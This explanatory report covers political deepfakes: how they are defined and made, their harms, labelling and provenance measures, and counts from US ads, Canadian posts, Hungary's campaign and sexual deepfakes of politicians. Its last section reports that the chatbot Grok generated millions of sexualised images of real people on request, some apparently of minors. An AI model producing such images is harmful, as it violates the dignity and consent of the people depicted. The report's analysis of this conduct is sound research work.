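# Political deepfakes: their spread, their social harms and the limits of labelling

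## What a political deepfake is and how it can be marked

A deepfake is a video, image or audio recording that someone has made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) so that a real person appears to say or do something they did not. A political deepfake depicts a politician or other public figure, or serves a political purpose. The category includes a fabricated speech by a head of state, a campaign advertisement that fakes a statement by an opponent, a fake nude of a member of parliament, and a comic clip that hardly anyone would mistake for news.

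The word "deepfake" dates from 2017. According to Ofcom's *Deepfake Defences* (2024), a discussion paper from the British communications regulator, it first described videos that put the faces of female celebrities on the bodies of pornographic actors. Journalists and researchers later extended it to still images and audio, and they have never fully agreed on what it covers.

Ofcom's definition of a deepfake includes content with no people in it, such as a fake picture of a battlefield. *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* (Walker, Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes a public database of political deepfakes that includes anything featuring or commenting on prominent political figures, issues or events, so a fake image of a bombing at the Pentagon qualifies. The European Union's AI Act has a wider definition, which covers AI-made content that "resembles existing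 persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so a realistic depiction of an invented person can count as a deepfake under EU law, but a depiction of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower cannot.

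AI imagery of invented people and places can mislead, but it does not use a real person's likeness, so nobody is harmed by being depicted. A count that mixes it with fabricated footage of real politicians is therefore hard to interpret. The EU definition is also narrower than the everyday one in one respect, because the content must be able to pass as authentic. A sexual image of a minister on a website that advertises its contents as fakes might fail that test, even though it exploits a real person.

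Deepfakes are distinct from "cheap fakes", a term Paris and Donovan coined in *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* for cruder manipulations that need only ordinary software, or none, such as using a lookalike, editing a photo in Photoshop or putting a new caption on old footage. The best-known political example is a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, which someone slowed down so that she seemed to slur her words. A cheap fake may deceive as well as a deepfake does, so it is the natural comparison for any claim that AI has made political lying more effective.

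Not every use of AI on a picture produces a deepfake. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) sets out a scale that runs from colour correction and cropping, through edits that thin out a crowd or erase a banner, to techniques that attribute fabricated words or actions to someone. Edits in the middle of the scale are hard to classify, because erasing a banner from a news photograph can considerably change the impression of a rally without inventing anyone's words or presence.

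### How people make them

In a face swap, software replaces the face in existing footage with another person's and keeps the pose, lighting and background. The early method trained neural networks on many pictures of both people. One network, the encoder, learned to compress any face into a short numerical description of its pose and expression. A separate decoder for each person learned to rebuild that person's face from the description. Running one person's description through the other person's decoder produced the swap.

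Lip-sync redraws only the area around the mouth to match a new soundtrack, so footage of a genuine speech can be turned into a false one. Reenactment, a related technique, uses an actor's expressions and head movements to control the target's face. The soundtrack often comes from voice cloning, in which a model learns a voice from recordings, then either reads typed text in that voice or converts another speaker's recording into it. Cloned audio also circulates without video, which leaves listeners no images to check for signs of forgery.

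Systems that generate images or video from a text prompt need no original footage of the scene. Many current systems use diffusion. During training, developers add increasing amounts of random noise to real images or video, and the model learns to remove it step by step. To make something new, the model starts from noise and gradually removes it, guided by the user's description. Gazis and colleagues see this kind of generation as a move from tampering with evidence to fabricating whole events.

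Makers usually finish a deepfake by blending edges, matching colours and re-encoding the file for the platform where it will appear. This final stage can hide the traces that detection software looks for.

Deepfakes now take less money and skill to make, largely because the models are trained once, in advance. Early face swaps required training on each person, according to *Why Fake?* (2026), while later models can swap the faces of people who were not in their training data. Companies train large general models, and the user only has to type a sentence. Ofcom says that older tools demanded technical expertise, while basic computer literacy is now enough. It points to apps that wrap the models in a simple interface, including "nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (Weedon, François and Ponak, 2026) puts the cost of producing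 one more piece of synthetic content at near zero. Politicians are easy targets because their interviews and speeches provide plenty of footage and audio.

### What the content asks of the viewer

The same face swap can be used in a hoax or a comedy sketch, so it is more useful to sort political deepfakes by the response they are meant to produce than by the technique used to make them.

Some political deepfakes are meant to be believed. A fabricated confession or a fake order to surrender works only if people think the recording is real. Others are meant to be funny. The Commission defines satirical works as those intended to criticise society, politics, business or public figures through humour, and a deepfake can do that openly, using exaggeration to show that it isn't meant literally. Others are meant to provoke contempt, which they can do without being believed or very witty. Weedon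 and colleagues describe a style that commentators have begun to call "slopaganda", which borrows the look of cheap AI entertainment and relies on absurdity and cultural references. Their examples include videos from official Iranian diplomatic accounts in 2026, one of which shows Jesus punching Donald Trump into a fiery pit. Sexual deepfakes are meant to make viewers see the person shown, very often a woman, as degraded.

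One deepfake can serve several purposes at once. Ofcom sorts harmful deepfakes into those that demean, defraud and disinform, but acknowledges that the groups overlap, since sexual deepfakes of female journalists both humiliate the women in them and discourage critical reporting. The maker's followers may recognise a parody in a cloned voice as a joke, while someone who sees it a week later, cropped and without its caption, may take it for news. Walker and colleagues let their coders assign more than one communication goal to the same item, from satire to reputational damage, and acknowledge that the coding involves subjectivity and inference. Any figure for the share of political deepfakes that are satire therefore depends partly on coders' judgements about the makers' intentions.

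### Four routes to harm

Most people think of political deepfakes as doing harm by deception, where viewers mistake a fabrication for a real recording and act on it. The makers of the 2022 video in which Volodymyr Zelensky seemed to tell Ukrainian troops to lay down their arms presumably hoped for this. For deception to do political damage, the content has to reach people, they have to believe it, and the belief has to change something they do. Each step needs separate evidence, because people can see a deepfake without believing it, or believe it without acting on it.

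False information can also keep shaping people's judgements after they accept that it is false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. A voter may know that a candidate never took the bribe shown in a video and still like the candidate a little less. To the extent that deepfakes work this way, a notice that a video is fake would leave part of the damage in place even if every viewer read and believed it.

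A deepfake can harm the person it depicts even if it deceives no one. The clearest case is non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual or nude images that someone makes (here mostly with AI) or shares without the consent of the person depicted. Ofcom gives the example of a female political candidate, whose reputation, well-being and sexual autonomy such an image can harm even when its audience knows it is fake. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the effects of viewing deepfakes, makes the same point about reputation. The candidate needs the image removed, and a notice that AI produced it does very little for her.

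Unlike the other harms, doubt about genuine footage can arise where no deepfake exists. The liar's dividend is the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine footage as fake, an idea Ching and colleagues take from the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron. A politician caught on camera can blame AI, and the excuse is presumably more convincing the more the public has heard about deepfakes. Ordinary people can also call a real recording fake because they sincerely believe it is. Warnings from awareness campaigns may therefore add to the doubt.

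### Labels, provenance records, watermarks and detection

Labelling and watermarking AI content are different measures, though people often speak of them as one. Each depends on different people to carry it out.

A label is a visible notice, or a spoken one in audio, that AI made or altered the content. On political advertisements it is usually called a disclaimer. A specific warning is a notice that a particular video is a deepfake, whereas a generic warning is a notice only that deepfakes exist. A label works only if the poster discloses the use of AI or the platform discovers it, and the viewer then notices the label. Platforms use automated detection, provenance data and users' own disclosures to decide what to label, according to the law firm RPC's summary, *UK government publishes research briefing into labelling of GenAI content*.

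An AI label shows how content was made, but not whether it is true. An honest AI reconstruction of a real event may be labelled, while a genuine video with a false caption will not be. Ofcom's *Deepfake Defences 2* (2025) therefore treats AI labels separately from context annotations, which can indicate whether the content is accurate. Labelling only some content may also lead people to assume that unlabelled content is real, which is known as the implied authenticity effect.

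A provenance record is signed data attached to a file that records how, when and with what tool someone made or edited it. The main open technical standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, and users see its records as Content Credentials. The digital signature lets software check whether anyone has tampered with the record. A record is useful only if the toolmaker or camera maker writes it, every service that handles the file keeps it, a platform or app displays it, and the viewer looks at it. A screenshot loses the record because it copies only the picture. Unlike labels, provenance records can also be attached by photographers to genuine footage, which could help against the liar's dividend.

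A watermark is a faint pattern in the pixels or sound of the content that software can detect but people usually cannot perceive. The logo that some video generators stamp in a corner is also called a watermark, but it works as a label, and anyone can crop it out. Only the toolmaker can build the watermark into the tool, and somebody has to supply a detector that recognises it. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026), toolmakers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice will in most cases need at least two marking methods: signed, time-stamped metadata and an imperceptible watermark. They can also use fingerprinting, which reduces the content to a compact digital descriptor for later comparison and need not alter the file.

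After-the-fact detection is the only one of the four methods that can work on a deepfake whose maker does not cooperate. A platform, newsroom or viewer runs the file through software trained to distinguish the statistical traces of AI generation from those of a camera or microphone. The result is an estimate, and the method is the least settled of the four because generators improve and compression blurs the traces. A watermark detector instead looks for a deliberately added signal, and the absence of that signal does not show that a file is authentic, because some AI tools add no watermark.

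EU law divides the work similarly. Toolmakers must add a machine-readable mark to their output, and people who use the tools professionally must add a visible label to deepfakes, even if the hidden mark is present. Platforms that only host the content have no such duty under the AI Act, although the Commission strongly encourages them to preserve the marks. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* adds that the Act does not cover private persons who make deepfakes and spread them on social media with no regular economic benefit, so it does not require them to label anything.

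### Which evidence answers which question

Claims about political deepfakes draw on very different kinds of evidence, and much confusion comes from using one kind to answer a question that requires another.

| Evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Counts | How many deepfakes did researchers find, and how many views did they draw? | What the search missed, and whether anyone changed their mind |
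| Case reports | What happened in a particular incident? | How typical the incident is |
| Experiments | Does seeing a deepfake, or a warning, change people's answers on average? | Whether the effect holds in an ordinary feed, or lasts |
| Technical tests | Do marks survive editing and uploading, and does software find them? | Whether viewers notice or care |
| Laws and court records | What do the rules require, and how do judges and regulators apply them? | Whether makers of deepfakes behave differently |
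| Surveys | What do people say they have seen, fear and want? | Whether they really saw a deepfake, and what caused their opinion |

Walker and colleagues built their database partly because so many experiments use idealised settings and clips that the researchers made themselves. But they find fakes through news stories and prominent posts, so the database leans towards those that attracted attention. It is also hard to attribute a political outcome to one video, because people who saw it also saw many other messages.

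Experiments can isolate a cause if they include the right comparison. Ching and colleagues fault studies that show some participants a deepfake without giving others the same falsehood in another form, such as text. Without that second group, researchers can tell that the falsehood had an effect, but not whether the AI video made it more effective.

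## Counts of political deepfakes and their audiences

Researchers have counted political deepfakes as ads, posts, accounts and incidents, and their results can look contradictory. Spending on US political ads made with AI rose from almost nothing in 2024 to well over $100 million in 2026. Yet around Canada's 2025 election, harmful AI images drew about 0.1% of the views researchers recorded on X.

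### Paid ads in the 2026 US midterms

*'Not the AI election'* (Tuquero, 2024) reported that AI played a small part in the 2024 US campaign. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made ads in that whole election cycle. The group published three tallies before the November 2026 midterms.

| Date of tally | Ads | Estimated spending | Republican share of ads | Democratic share of ads | Ads with an AI disclaimer |
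|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 18% | 48% |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 11% | 31% |
| 15 October (ads up to 11 October) | 220 | more than $137 million | 81% | 12% | 27% |

The Wesleyan Media Project published the May figures in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) and the September figures in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). It relies on the tracking firm AdImpact for its spending estimates. The October party and disclaimer shares come from *AI ad blitz distorts US midterms* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP published by eNCA.

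Tallies of AI-made political ads can include ads that are not deepfakes. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes uses ranging from an AI-generated handshake that replaces stock footage to the likeness of a candidate. The May and September tallies do not separate these uses, so we cannot tell from them how many ads show an opponent saying something they never said.

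*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gives a post-election total, summarising a story from the journalism institute Poynter without naming who did the counting. The total is reported as more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which fits the Wesleyan base of under $50,000, so it may well be an update of the same tally. Deck also attributes 90% of the ads to Republican-affiliated groups. If the total does continue the Wesleyan list, the jump from 81% is surprising, because it would take nearly 200 more ads in the last three weeks, all Republican. The 90% may instead be a share of the money, where Republicans already had 88% in October.

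All these totals are minimums. Federal law does not require campaigns to disclose their use of AI, and an AI-made crowd or street scene can easily pass unnoticed. Michael Franz, a co-director of the Wesleyan Media Project, said in May that the project caught the obvious deepfakes but missed subtler uses.

The published share of AI ads with a disclaimer, 27%, is probably also too high because of how staff find the ads. They search for AI disclaimers, which should turn up most of the ads that have one. An ad without one is listed only if a journalist, AdImpact or one of the project's own coders notices the AI. To illustrate with an invented figure, suppose that by October the project had found only half of the ads without a disclaimer, but all of those with one, about 59. There would then have been about 380 AI ads in all, and roughly 15% of them would have carried a disclaimer.

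For the same reason, the fall from 48% to 27% is weak evidence that campaigns became less open. In May the coders had only just started work, so the list consisted largely of ads that had announced their use of AI or had made the news. By September it also included ads that coders had flagged and the team had confirmed, so the share with a disclaimer would probably have fallen even if advertisers had behaved as before. Campaigns may also have become somewhat less open. Between September and October, after the coders' flags had become part of the method, the list grew by 56 ads, but the number with a disclaimer grew by only eight or nine.

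The party gap is harder to explain away. The Republican share rose as the project came to rely less on press coverage, whereas it would probably have fallen if the gap came from reporters being keener to write about Republican attack ads. Republicans' larger budgets don't account for the gap either. The Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) puts ad spending in Senate races in the two weeks to 11 October at $267 million for Republican candidates and $196 million for Democrats. Republicans therefore had 58% of the two-party total, far below their 88% of AI ad spending.

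Travis Ridout, another co-director, told Rogelberg that Republican leaders' support for AI has made their voters more likely to respond neutrally or favourably to such ads. Isabel Linzer, an analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told PolitiFact that the Trump administration's regular use of AI imagery helps normalise it.

Spending is only a rough guide to how many people saw the ads. According to the Wesleyan Media Project, Republicans paid more per ad in this cycle because they depended more on outside groups. In those two weeks, they had 36% more money behind them in Senate races but only 20% more broadcast television spots. Nichols and Kight (2026), in *GOP's war for eyeballs*, identified North Carolina as the only battleground where Republicans had been spending more for fewer ad views.

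The AI ads were also a small part of all campaign advertising. Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, cites an AdImpact estimate of more than $10 billion for the total. The $137 million in the October tally is less than 1.4% of that, and the post-election $187 million is under 2%. The share varied widely between contests, and AI ads featured prominently in some of the most expensive ones, including the Texas Senate race.

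### Images on social media in the 2025 Canadian election

For *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2026) collected 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit between 24 and 29 April 2025. Canadians voted on 28 April. Most of the posts were presumably not paid advertisements. The researchers searched X for terms such as party leaders' names and political hashtags, leaving out reposts and accounts with fewer than 100 followers. They ran similar searches on Bluesky and took Reddit posts from a chosen set of forums.

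They then ran every image through detection software trained on more than five million real and AI-made pictures. It flagged 5.9% of the images overall: 7.9% on X, 3.3% on Reddit and 2.2% on Bluesky. The study calls all the flagged images deepfakes, but the software looks for signs of AI generation whether or not a picture shows a real person. The category therefore includes artwork, symbolic illustrations and, as the researchers acknowledge, many simple logo edits and overlays.

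The researchers tested the software on 1,057 real and 163 AI-made images from the same platforms, which they had checked by hand. It passed 99.2% of the real images and caught 77.9% of the AI-made ones. Because it misses more than a fifth of AI images, they regard 5.9% as an underestimate. A standard correction takes account of both kinds of error:

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

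For the whole sample this gives (5.9 − 0.8) ÷ (77.9 − 0.8), or about 6.6%, so the researchers are right about the total. On Bluesky the correction lowers the share from 2.2% to about 1.8%, because AI images were so rare there that false alarms outnumbered misses. More than a third of the flagged Bluesky images would then be real. These corrections are rough, because the false alarm rate is based on only eight or nine mistakes.

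To find out who posted AI images, Livernoche and colleagues had a language model judge each account's politics from its five most recent posts. The detection software flagged 9.2% of images from right-leaning accounts as AI-generated, compared with 3.9% from left-leaning ones. Part of that gap arose because X had both more AI images and far more right-leaning accounts than Bluesky. On X alone, the shares were 9.7% for right-leaning accounts and 6.5% for left-leaning ones, and on Bluesky they were 1.7% and 2.0%. Most of the accounts that posted many AI images had modest followings.

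A second model sorted the flagged posts by apparent purpose. Harmless political images, including satire, and images with no political content together made up 49.4% of the posts, which the paper describes as most of them, though it is just under half. The other categories were attacks on people or groups, conspiracy claims, propaganda, hate, and fabricated scenes that imitate news photographs.

Most of these images drew few views. In view counts taken on X six months later, AI images accounted for 0.5% of all views and politically harmful ones for 0.1%. AI images were 7.9% of the X posts in the sample, so the average one drew about a seventeenth as many views as the average post with a real image. Removal doesn't explain the difference, since 13.8% of the AI posts and 13.0% of the others had disappeared by then. Fabricated news-style images were a partial exception. They were less common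 but drew more views than attacks, propaganda and most other political categories.

The finding applies to still images on three platforms over six days in the spring of 2025. It does not cover video or audio, or anything posted on TikTok, Instagram, Facebook or YouTube. DFRLab's *Deepfake video of Canadian Prime Minister reaches millions on TikTok, X* (2025) describes a video that the study's design could not have captured. The video showed Mark Carney announcing fictitious car regulations and first appeared on TikTok directly before the same election. It drew millions of views, even though it had an AI label, fact-checkers debunked it and it was eventually taken down. Influencers on TikTok continued to repeat its claims. One such video is compatible with a low average, because a few posts usually get a large share of the views on social media, but it shows that the average is a poor guide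 to the worst case.

### Networks of accounts

*Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026), a report from McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, identifies a network of at least 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that used deepfakes of real influencers, some of them Canadian, to push divisive content about the trade war between the United States and Canada. The operators took the influencers' footage, added AI voices and altered their lip movements to match scripts that were often also written by AI. Between 7 August and the report's publication on 12 November 2026, the accounts posted 3,201 videos, which drew 22.1 million views.

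These videos used the faces of influencers rather than politicians, so a search for deepfakes of politicians would have missed them. *AI deepfakes use Canadian influencers' faces to spread political disinformation* (Serapio, 2026) includes an interview with Cole Bennett, a political commentator whose face was used. He learned of the fakes when followers sent him the videos. The network also posted about Alberta's referendum, the elections in Quebec and British Columbia, and the US midterms. The researchers concluded that its operators were almost certainly outside North America but could not identify them.

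The 22.1 million views average about 6,900 per video, which is a modest audience. Each view is a single play, so one frequent user may account for dozens of views.

The number of accounts is also a poor guide to audience size. *Slopaganda* (Ross, Steel and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 YouTube channels that promoted Alberta's secession from Canada and had nearly 40 million views in total. That is about 2 million views per channel, compared with about 75,000 per account in the influencer network. The YouTube channels used AI avatars and paid voice actors, so they do not belong in a count of deepfakes, but they may have misled viewers in Alberta just as much.

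### Hungary's 2026 campaign and the incident databases

In Hungary the governing party, Fidesz, made AI videos central to its 2026 election campaign. *Hungary's 2026 Election*, by Krekó, Demény and colleagues, describes AI scenes of war and AI depictions of the opposition leader, Péter Magyar, as a puppet of Volodymyr Zelensky and Ursula von der Leyen. Paid promotion helped spread the material despite platform restrictions on political ads. When a platform removed an ad, the advertiser relaunched it at once, and some relaunched ads stayed up for hours before they were removed again.

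The paper calls the scale unprecedented in the EU but gives no count of the videos or their views. Its evidence of reach is a telephone survey of 1,000 adults, which the Political Capital Institute conducted from 23 to 26 March 2026. In it, 73% said they had come across AI-generated content on social media, and 37% said manipulated content had fooled them at some point.

A survey like this can reach people whom a search of public posts would miss, and it measures how many people saw deepfakes rather than how many times they were played. But people have to recognise AI content to report it. Of those who had encountered deepfake videos, 52% said they had been unsure whether a video was real. Some of the 73% may have had genuine footage in mind, and some of the others may have seen deepfakes without realising. The 37% can only include people who later found out that they had been fooled. Krekó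 and colleagues also write that AI content often reaches more people than traditional political material, but their survey did not compare the two.

The Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, which Walker and colleagues built from news stories and prominent posts, counts incidents, as does the *Deepfakes Tracker* from the Social Media Lab at Toronto Metropolitan University. A clip with ten million views and one with a few hundred can each count as one incident.

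One of the tracker's stated aims is to monitor the prevalence of deepfakes, but its record depends heavily on which incidents attract attention. If newsrooms stopped covering AI ads once they became routine, the number of recorded incidents could fall while the number of deepfakes rose. These databases are more useful for showing the range of targets, formats and purposes than for measuring prevalence.

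### Flood or small audience

The various totals cannot be added together or ranked, because they have different units and different measures of the audience.

| Source | What it counts | Total | Evidence about the audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wesleyan Media Project | Political ads made partly or wholly with AI | 220 by 11 October 2026 | Estimated spending of more than $137 million |
| Livernoche and colleagues | Posts with AI-made images | About 11,000 of 187,778 | 0.5% of views on X |
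| Steel | Accounts in one network | At least 293, with 3,201 videos | 22.1 million views |
| Krekó and colleagues | People who recall seeing AI content | 73% of 1,000 adults | The same survey answers |
| Incident databases | Reported incidents | Depends on what the staff find | None in the count itself |

A single network posted over 3,000 deepfake videos in about three months, and spending on AI ads in the United States rose more than 2,700-fold between the 2024 cycle and October 2026. That spending started from almost nothing, however, and AI ads remained below 2% of campaign advertising.

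The Canadian view counts are good evidence that political deepfakes have a small organic reach, meaning the views a post gets when nobody pays to promote it. An unpaid post from an account with few followers usually gets few views, whether or not AI made the picture. But advertisers pay for their audience, and a television spot reaches whoever is watching the channel. The 0.1% figure from X therefore can't be used to estimate how many Texans saw an AI ad on television, nor the $137 million to estimate how far an ordinary user's fake image spreads.

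Press coverage adds an audience that neither measure counts. One AI ad in the Michigan Senate race, aimed at the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed, came from a political committee that reported spending just over $92,000 on advertising against him. Spending on the average ad in the October tally was more than $600,000. Yet AFP opened its story on AI in the midterms with the El-Sayed ad, and eNCA, a South African broadcaster, published the story. Readers of such a story learn that the ad is fake as they learn what is in it, so they are hardly deceived in the ordinary sense, but they still see the candidate's name beside the accusation. A campaign can get a lot of attention from a cheap ad this way, and the coverage may lead the public to overestimate how common such ads are.

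AI seems to have become a routine part of paid political advertising in the United States, especially on the Republican side, while most AI images that ordinary users post seem to reach hardly anyone. The Carney clip and the influencer network suggest that unpaid AI video can spread much further than still images on X did in 2025, but nobody has measured its share of all the political video that people watch.

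Even a complete count of views would not show whether anyone voted differently. New York University's Center on Tech Policy judged in an October 2026 report, quoted by eNCA, that political "slopaganda" is probably better at mobilising voters or raising money than at changing which candidate people choose. It also suggested that such content, like internet memes, may not hold attention for long as people see more of it.

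The election results are consistent with that judgement but don't confirm it. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, notes that James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the midterms, won the Texas Senate race, and Republicans suffered heavy losses elsewhere. Fidesz also lost in Hungary. Krekó and colleagues attribute this partly to public dislike of AI in politics, since 90% of their respondents called its use entirely unacceptable. They also mention a trusted challenger, voters' fatigue with government disinformation and strong independent media. With so many causes, a defeat doesn't prove that the videos had no effect. Without the ads, Talarico might have won by more, or by less if the ads angered people.

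The Center's doubts are also only about whether AI ads change which candidate people choose. An ad that changes no one's choice can still affect a close race by raising money or getting a party's own supporters to the polls.

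## Sexual deepfakes of politicians: measurements, testimony and removal laws

A sexual deepfake can injure the person it depicts without affecting votes, so view counts and election results don't measure most of its harm. The best-measured outbreak began on X in the last days of 2025, when users discovered that Grok, the platform's chatbot, would edit photographs on request to make people appear undressed. Most of the people in the pictures were not famous, but some were senior politicians. Regulators in Britain and the European Union are still deciding whether X broke the law.

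### The Grok case

On 29 December 2025, X gave users a feature for altering real photos, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Elon Musk's company xAI owned X and made the chatbot Grok. Grok has a public account on X, so a user could reply to someone else's photo, ask Grok to change it, and have the altered picture appear in public.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, date the surge in Grok's images to 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days, Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. On 3 January, Fatimah (2026) reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* that a post on the account had admitted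 "lapses in safeguards". Three days later, Chan (2026) described protests from governments around the world in *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*.

X limited the feature to paying users on 8 or 9 January (reports differ), and about a week later it said that nobody could use the Grok account to put real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that the account then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limits did not cover Grok's separate app and website.

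### Three counts of the images

Two estimates of the scale came out on 22 January. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online hate and disinformation, based its estimate on a random sample of the images Grok had produced over 11 days. The New York Times used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), published for the research group AI Forensics, had already given a count, mostly covering the days before the surge.

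| | CCDH | Conger and colleagues | Bouchaud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 29 December to 8 January | 31 December to 8 January | 25 December to 1 January |
| Images examined | 20,000 | 525,000, all from 1 to 7 January | 20,000 |
| What counted | Anyone in a sexual position, in underwear, swimwear or similar, or coated in fluid meant to look sexual | Sexualised images of women | Anyone in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini |
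| Share of images | 65% | At least 41% | 53% |
| Estimated total | About 3 million of 4.6 million | At least 1.8 million of 4.4 million | None given |

CCDH's sample was large enough to make chance a minor concern. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the exact count, which was 12,995 sexualised images out of 20,000. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error is:

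margin = 1.96 × √(share × (1 − share) ÷ sample size)

A share of 0.65 in a sample of 20,000 has a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points. Across 4.6 million images, that is about 31,000 either way, so sampling error alone would put the total between 2.97 and 3.03 million.

Classification errors could affect the estimate far more than sampling error. CCDH used AI to help sort the images, and its definition of sexualised images included swimwear. If one in ten of the images it counted as sexualised were innocuous beach pictures, the total would fall by 300,000, about ten times the sampling margin.

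The count also does not measure how many people suffered abuse. The Independent explains that CCDH did not examine the original pictures or the users' requests, so it could not tell whether Grok had edited a photograph or invented the whole scene, whether the original was already sexual, or whether the person shown had agreed. Some of the 3 million may show no real person and so not be deepfakes.

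Bouchaud offers indirect evidence on consent. Of 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, 95.3% were replies, and 97.5% of those replies were under someone else's post. These figures make widespread lack of consent very likely, but they don't show how common it was, because only about a quarter or more of the mentions were requests for images and the original poster was not always the person pictured.

The Times's figure of 1.8 million is lower than CCDH's 3 million partly because the Times counted only women. In Bouchaud's sample, women made up 81% of the people in minimal attire. If the same share held in CCDH's sample, about 2.4 million of its images would show women. The rest of the gap is probably due to stricter classification by the Times, whose reporters called their figure conservative.

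The estimate for children is much less secure because CCDH scaled it up to 23,338 from only 101 images in its sample. Chance alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. False alarms also distort a count more when the images being counted are rare. If the software wrongly flagged one image in a thousand, about 20 of the 101 would be mistakes, unless a person caught them. Bouchaud checked by hand the images of people who looked 18 or younger and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal attire. These made up 0.15% of Bouchaud's sample, compared with 0.5% for CCDH, although the periods and definitions differ.

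Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse. CCDH's figure is a central estimate, not a minimum, and its category is not a legal one, since a picture of a child in a bikini may or may not meet a given country's definition of abuse material. The finding is not minor even at Bouchaud's lower rate, which would mean about 7,000 such images if it had held throughout CCDH's 11 days.

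Conger and colleagues compare the surge with one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, now closed, which held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Grok produced far more, but much of its output consisted of still images of people in swimwear rather than sexual videos, so the numbers do not measure the same degree of abuse. The more important difference may be that people had to visit the forum, whereas Grok's pictures appeared among ordinary posts, where the woman shown and her followers could easily see them.

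Better counts would need better access to X's data. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that the research group AlgorithmWatch asked X for data in June 2025 to study the spread of undressing tools. X refused in the same wording it had used with many other researchers, and did not answer the group's complaint. At the end of 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for offences that included failing to give researchers access to public data.

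### Politicians among the people depicted

CCDH identified two politicians in Grok's sexualised images: Swedish deputy prime minister Ebba Busch and former US vice president Kamala Harris. The other people it named were mostly singers and actresses.

The sample included two named politicians, but that does not establish how many appear in the full set. Each of the 20,000 sampled images represents about 231 in the full set. If Busch appeared in just one of them, the best estimate would be about 230 sexualised images of her, though with sampling error the true number could plausibly be anywhere from fewer than ten to about 1,300.

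Bouchaud found public figures in 6% of images and identified more than 350 individuals. About a third were political figures, including Ursula von der Leyen, Keir Starmer, Narendra Modi and the French left-wing politician Manon Aubry. Donald Trump, Musk and several footballers appeared most often. The count covered Grok images of every kind, so the images of these people were not necessarily sexual. The great majority of people depicted were not recognisable public figures, so a law written with ministers and film stars in mind would miss most of those who needed it.

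In June 2026, after the scandal, the magazine Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and of one elected American woman still accessible on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

In December 2024 the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, searched deepfake websites for members of Congress. It found more than 35,000 mentions of sexual material depicting 26 members, 25 of them women. Roughly one in six of the about 150 women in Congress was affected, compared with one of the nearly 400 men.

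The group calculated that women were about 70 times as likely as men to be targeted. The gap is very large, but the search found only one man, and finding a second would have halved the ratio. Several mentions may also refer to the same video, which can appear under many titles and on many pages. Most of the material disappeared from the sites soon after the group alerted congressional offices, an outcome few private citizens could expect.

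Cara Hunter, a member of the Northern Ireland Assembly, has spoken publicly about a pornographic video that spread on WhatsApp in the weeks before the May 2022 election. She describes it as a deepfake. Strangers sent her sexual messages, and she had to keep campaigning among voters who might have seen the video. A candidate in that position has no good way to respond, because denying the video publicly makes more people aware of it.

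Hunter kept her seat by only 14 votes, so the video could easily have cost her the election. But no one can tell from the result how many votes she lost because people believed it, or gained because others were angry on her behalf.

A count of sexual deepfakes of sitting politicians cannot show whether such abuse keeps women out of politics, because it leaves out women who were deterred from standing. To measure that effect, researchers would have to compare women who considered standing and expected this kind of abuse with those who considered standing but did not expect it. Testimony from women in office may also understate the problem, because it comes only from those who carried on.

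### Why a label does not cure the harm

The Grok case comes close to a natural test of labelling. The images appeared on the account of a well-known AI chatbot, often beneath a user's public request, so anyone who saw one there could tell that AI had made it. This disclosed their origin more clearly than most labels do, but the women were still harmed. One woman quoted by Conger and colleagues objected that she had not given permission and wanted the picture deleted, not that people would think it was real.

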